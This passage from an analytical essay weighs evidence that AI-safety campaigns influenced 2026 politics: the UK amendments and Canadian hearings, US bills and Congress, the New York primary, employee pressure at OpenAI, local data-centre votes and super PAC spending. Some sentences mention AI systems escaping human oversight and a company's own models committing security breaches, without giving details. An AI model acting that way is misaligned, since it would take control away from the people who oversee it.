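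No one has published a study like this about AI risk. The next best method is to trace how a decision came about: whether the people who made it had met advocates beforehand, whether they used the advocates' wording, and what else could have prompted them. Tracing can make it believable that a campaign influenced the decision, but it can't show what would have happened without the campaign.

### Debates in Britain and hearings in Canada

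ControlAI says its work led to two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in the House of Lords. By March 2026 a member of its coalition had also submitted an amendment to a UK cybersecurity bill. The amendment described superintelligent AI as systems that could compromise national security by themselves and escape human oversight.

The evidence that the campaign led to this amendment is fairly strong. The lawmaker had already joined the coalition, the description resembles the campaign's statement about national security, and it would be unusual for a cybersecurity bill to define superintelligence unless somebody had suggested it. ControlAI's claim about the debates is also plausible, because more than a hundred lawmakers had joined its campaign and few others were raising the subject with them. However, ControlAI is describing its own success to possible donors.

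Any member can submit an amendment, so the campaign had to convince only one member to submit this one. Changing the law takes a majority, and usually the government's support. The amendment is not evidence that the campaign has either, and in September the government refused to back a ban on superintelligence.

The Canadian evidence is similar. ControlAI, which had one employee in the country, says its work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Andrea Miotti and a colleague from ControlAI testified, as did people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute. Advocates got their views heard, but a committee that had decided to study the danger on its own initiative might have invited many of the same people, since they are among the best-known people warning about it. ControlAI's claim would be stronger if the committee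 began planning the hearings after ControlAI's first briefings.

### What prompted members of Congress

In Washington, the influence of events is easier to see than the influence of briefings. At a House roundtable in April 2026, Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether the AI race might mean "engineering our own destruction". Many members also worried about Anthropic's announcement that it was restricting access to a model called Mythos, according to the article from Rep. Dave Min's office. Anthropic claimed the model was powerful enough to threaten the security of banks and government agencies. Members had therefore just heard a warning from a company with a commercial interest in AI, as well as whatever advocates had told their staff.

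In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to develop self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were soon negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill. LaCasse cites a Semafor report in which people familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motivation. This is unusually direct evidence that the resignation influenced the senators, although the sources were anonymous and had reasons to present the bill as a response to a dramatic event.

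Coxon's resignation is hard to classify as either an incident or persuasion, because it was news but also an argument about extinction from someone who had given up his job to make it. García Martínez had relied on similar credibility when she showed lawmakers the names on the 2023 extinction statement.

Senator Josh Hawley's response is easier to explain because the Hugging Face attack prompted it. He wrote to OpenAI about a Senate investigation into the attack and asked 16 questions about the attack and how OpenAI responded.

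Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and pause AI development more broadly, which is close to what ControlAI and PauseAI want. He had been in contact with advocates for months. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that by the spring he had appeared in a popular video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a nonprofit that studies how AI could evade human control. Advocates therefore probably influenced the bill's content, but Sanders may have sought them out because he was already worried. He also arranged a closed briefing for other lawmakers with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The briefing came after reports of his plan, so it could have influenced his colleagues but not his decision to write a bill.

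The people close to Klobuchar's talks thought her bill was the only realistic chance of a federal AI safety law before the midterms. After the election, a spokesman for an industry-backed campaign group was still telling supporters of regulation that they would need 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats won control of the House, and before the election they had prepared for a select committee on AI with the power to demand evidence. Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, two members with technical backgrounds, had led the push for the committee.

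California went further and passed two laws. One will have a state agency designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new advanced models, and the other will create a register of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to be able to shut a system down, which a bill the governor vetoed two years earlier would have required. The laws show that legislators are willing to regulate advanced AI, but not which of the many people lobbying them persuaded them.

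On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord looks more like a response to pressure for regulation than evidence that anyone in the White House had become convinced of the danger. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and companies facing demands for binding rules had a reason to offer something weaker. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Advocates may still have had some influence on what the accord covered, since they had asked for outside scrutiny.

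### The New York primary

Voters in New York's 12th congressional district had an unusual chance to choose a candidate known mainly for AI safety. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman with a graduate degree in computer science, had led the effort to pass the state's AI transparency law. In his campaign for Congress, he called for independent safety tests and plans for a possible emergency shutdown. He lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher by about 35% to 39%, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

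Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, spent more than $8 million against Bores. Committees that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, including more than $13 million from a committee in the Public First network, which Anthropic indirectly funds. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg backed Lasher with at least $10 million. If Bloomberg's money is counted against Bores, the totals are about $18 million against him and $19 million for him, a much smaller gap than in the AI money alone.

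Both AI networks could claim to have affected the race. When Leading the Future entered it in November 2025, traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, gave Bores a 10% chance of winning and Lasher 61%. The day before the vote, they gave Bores 31% and Lasher 68%. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by making him famous. But the other candidates' combined chances had fallen from 29% to 1%, so he might have gained from the narrowing field even without any advertisements. An independent poll in April had him nine points behind. Polls in May put the gap at four points or less, and some had him ahead.

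Lasher's victory over Bores is weak evidence about whether voters want AI regulation, because Lasher also supported much of it. He promised to back a national halt to data centre construction and limits on government use of AI, and said in his victory speech that he would not take orders from either AI company that had tried to influence the race. He also had the support of the governor and of his mentor, the retiring congressman. Bores's volunteers may have persuaded many people at the door, even though Bores lost to a candidate with those advantages.

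Bores later said that the spending against him had raised the profile of AI as an issue. He has an obvious reason to see his defeat that way, but some later events support his claim.

### Pressure from employees

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. After the Bores race, he withdrew the second donation amid strong objections from OpenAI's employees, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The link between discussion and result is stronger here than in most of the legislative cases, because the employees objected to a specific donation and worked with the person who could withdraw it. He might also have decided that the group was spending his money badly, since its attacks had given Bores so much publicity.

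The effect of *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter that AI company employees published in July, is less clear. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and by October leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The similar titles suggest that the letter influenced at least how Amodei described the problem. But the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month as the letter, and Anthropic had found security breaches by its own models. Executives could have reached the same conclusion from these incidents. Records of what employees asked for internally, and when, would help distinguish the employees' influence from that of the incidents.

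An employee can argue with an executive more than once and can threaten to leave. That gives employees influence that strangers on social media don't have, whether the argument happens in a meeting room or on company chat.

### Towns that voted against data centres

Opponents of data centres have the most concrete results. Forty-three cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centre development, and several Democrats won major races after campaigning on the issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Gina Hinojosa became governor-elect of Texas and Sherrod Brown won a Senate race in Ohio. Two years earlier, the cryptocurrency industry had spent more than $40 million to remove Brown from the Senate.

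These victories came in a very good year for Democrats. They led Republicans by 51% to 39% in Quinnipiac's September poll on control of the House, so many of the candidates might have won without mentioning data centres. The 43 city votes are better evidence, because people were deciding on the issue itself.

Residents have argued about data centres at local meetings, where they can question officials and see how many neighbours agree with them. That could create common knowledge and make opposition easier to express. But residents may have opposed the data centres before any meeting was held. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Meetings may have turned an existing view into a vote, which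 would still be an important political effect.

The Tea Party study's method would work better here than for protests about extinction, because many towns hold hearings on similar proposals. A researcher could check whether bad weather reduced attendance and whether councils were then more likely to approve the project. Online groups could complicate the comparison, since residents who stay home because of a storm can still email their council.

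Campaigners against existential risk can't count these votes as evidence that people accept their argument. A city that restricts data centres because of noise may only send a project to another town. There are signs that the two concerns overlap, though. After winning re-election in Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff said technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that AI "risks human extinction". He brought extinction into a speech for a general audience by linking it to a complaint about wealth and power, much as McCoy had recommended.

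### Money on both sides

The midterms also showed how the industry responds to demands for regulation. Leading the Future initially announced $140 million in commitments, while Public First raised money for candidates who wanted stricter rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
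| Congressional candidates supported | 48 | 17 |
| Winners among them | 41 | 10 |

The success rates of Leading the Future (85%) and Public First (59%) don't show which group's money was more effective. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway, and nobody knows how Public First's candidates would have done without its support. Two of Public First's winners, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, had already written major state AI laws. Electing them puts people who favour regulation into Congress without anyone having to persuade its current members.

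Industry support didn't guarantee politicians' loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. But opponents of regulation need less from politicians than supporters do, because a federal bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and the industry can stop it at any of those points.

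Both networks spent heavily in the primaries and much less afterwards. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, says the industry's committees changed tactics because of a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. Only 5% of AI committees' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had reported $34 million in cash across its network.

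If politicians now see the industry's support as a liability, public opinion has had a political effect without any new law. However, Public First, which wants stricter rules, also largely withdrew from general elections. Both groups may have expected their money to matter more in primaries, where fewer people vote. Voters may also dislike Public First's connection to Anthropic. A reader of Transformer's article wrote that Bores would have been more credible without millions from the company. Supporters of AI safety used the money to answer the industry's attacks, but it also risked discrediting them by linking them to an AI company.

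Leading the Future also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules. If groups can hide their spending this way, later comparisons of money and votes will be harder to trust.

### Party lines and the attack on Altman's home

Republicans seemed more worried about AI than average in early 2026. In the Fox News poll, 58% of them were extremely or very concerned that AI would take control of humans, compared with 52% of all voters. By autumn, polls showed Republicans less worried than average.

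| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI (ABC, October) | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| AI is bad for society (ABC, October) | 63% | 58% | 47% |

This could be a sign of growing partisan division. Trump opposed slowing AI development and dismissed the warnings, while Democrats campaigned against technology companies, so voters may have followed their parties. But the spring and autumn polls asked different questions, and Republicans may fear losing control to machines more than other dangers. Repeating the Fox News question would be an easy way to check whether the division has grown.

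The parties still agreed on some goals. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Eight in ten adults overall thought this should be a government priority (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A campaign could therefore lose Republicans' support for slowing AI down but keep their support for safety rules in general.

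Campaigners did not necessarily cause the division. Industry-backed committees had called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of helping Anthropic, and the president had his own reasons for opposing a slowdown. Democrats could also have turned against AI because they disliked the billionaires supporting Trump.

Violence has had even less visible effect on the polls. Expectations of harm from AI were about the same in September as before someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in April, although they might have risen without the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers", but in September he was urging Congress to pass mandatory safety rules. In November voters elected candidates who wanted stricter regulation. Some lawmakers could still have avoided meeting advocates after the attack because they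 didn't want to be seen with them, which opinion polls wouldn't show.
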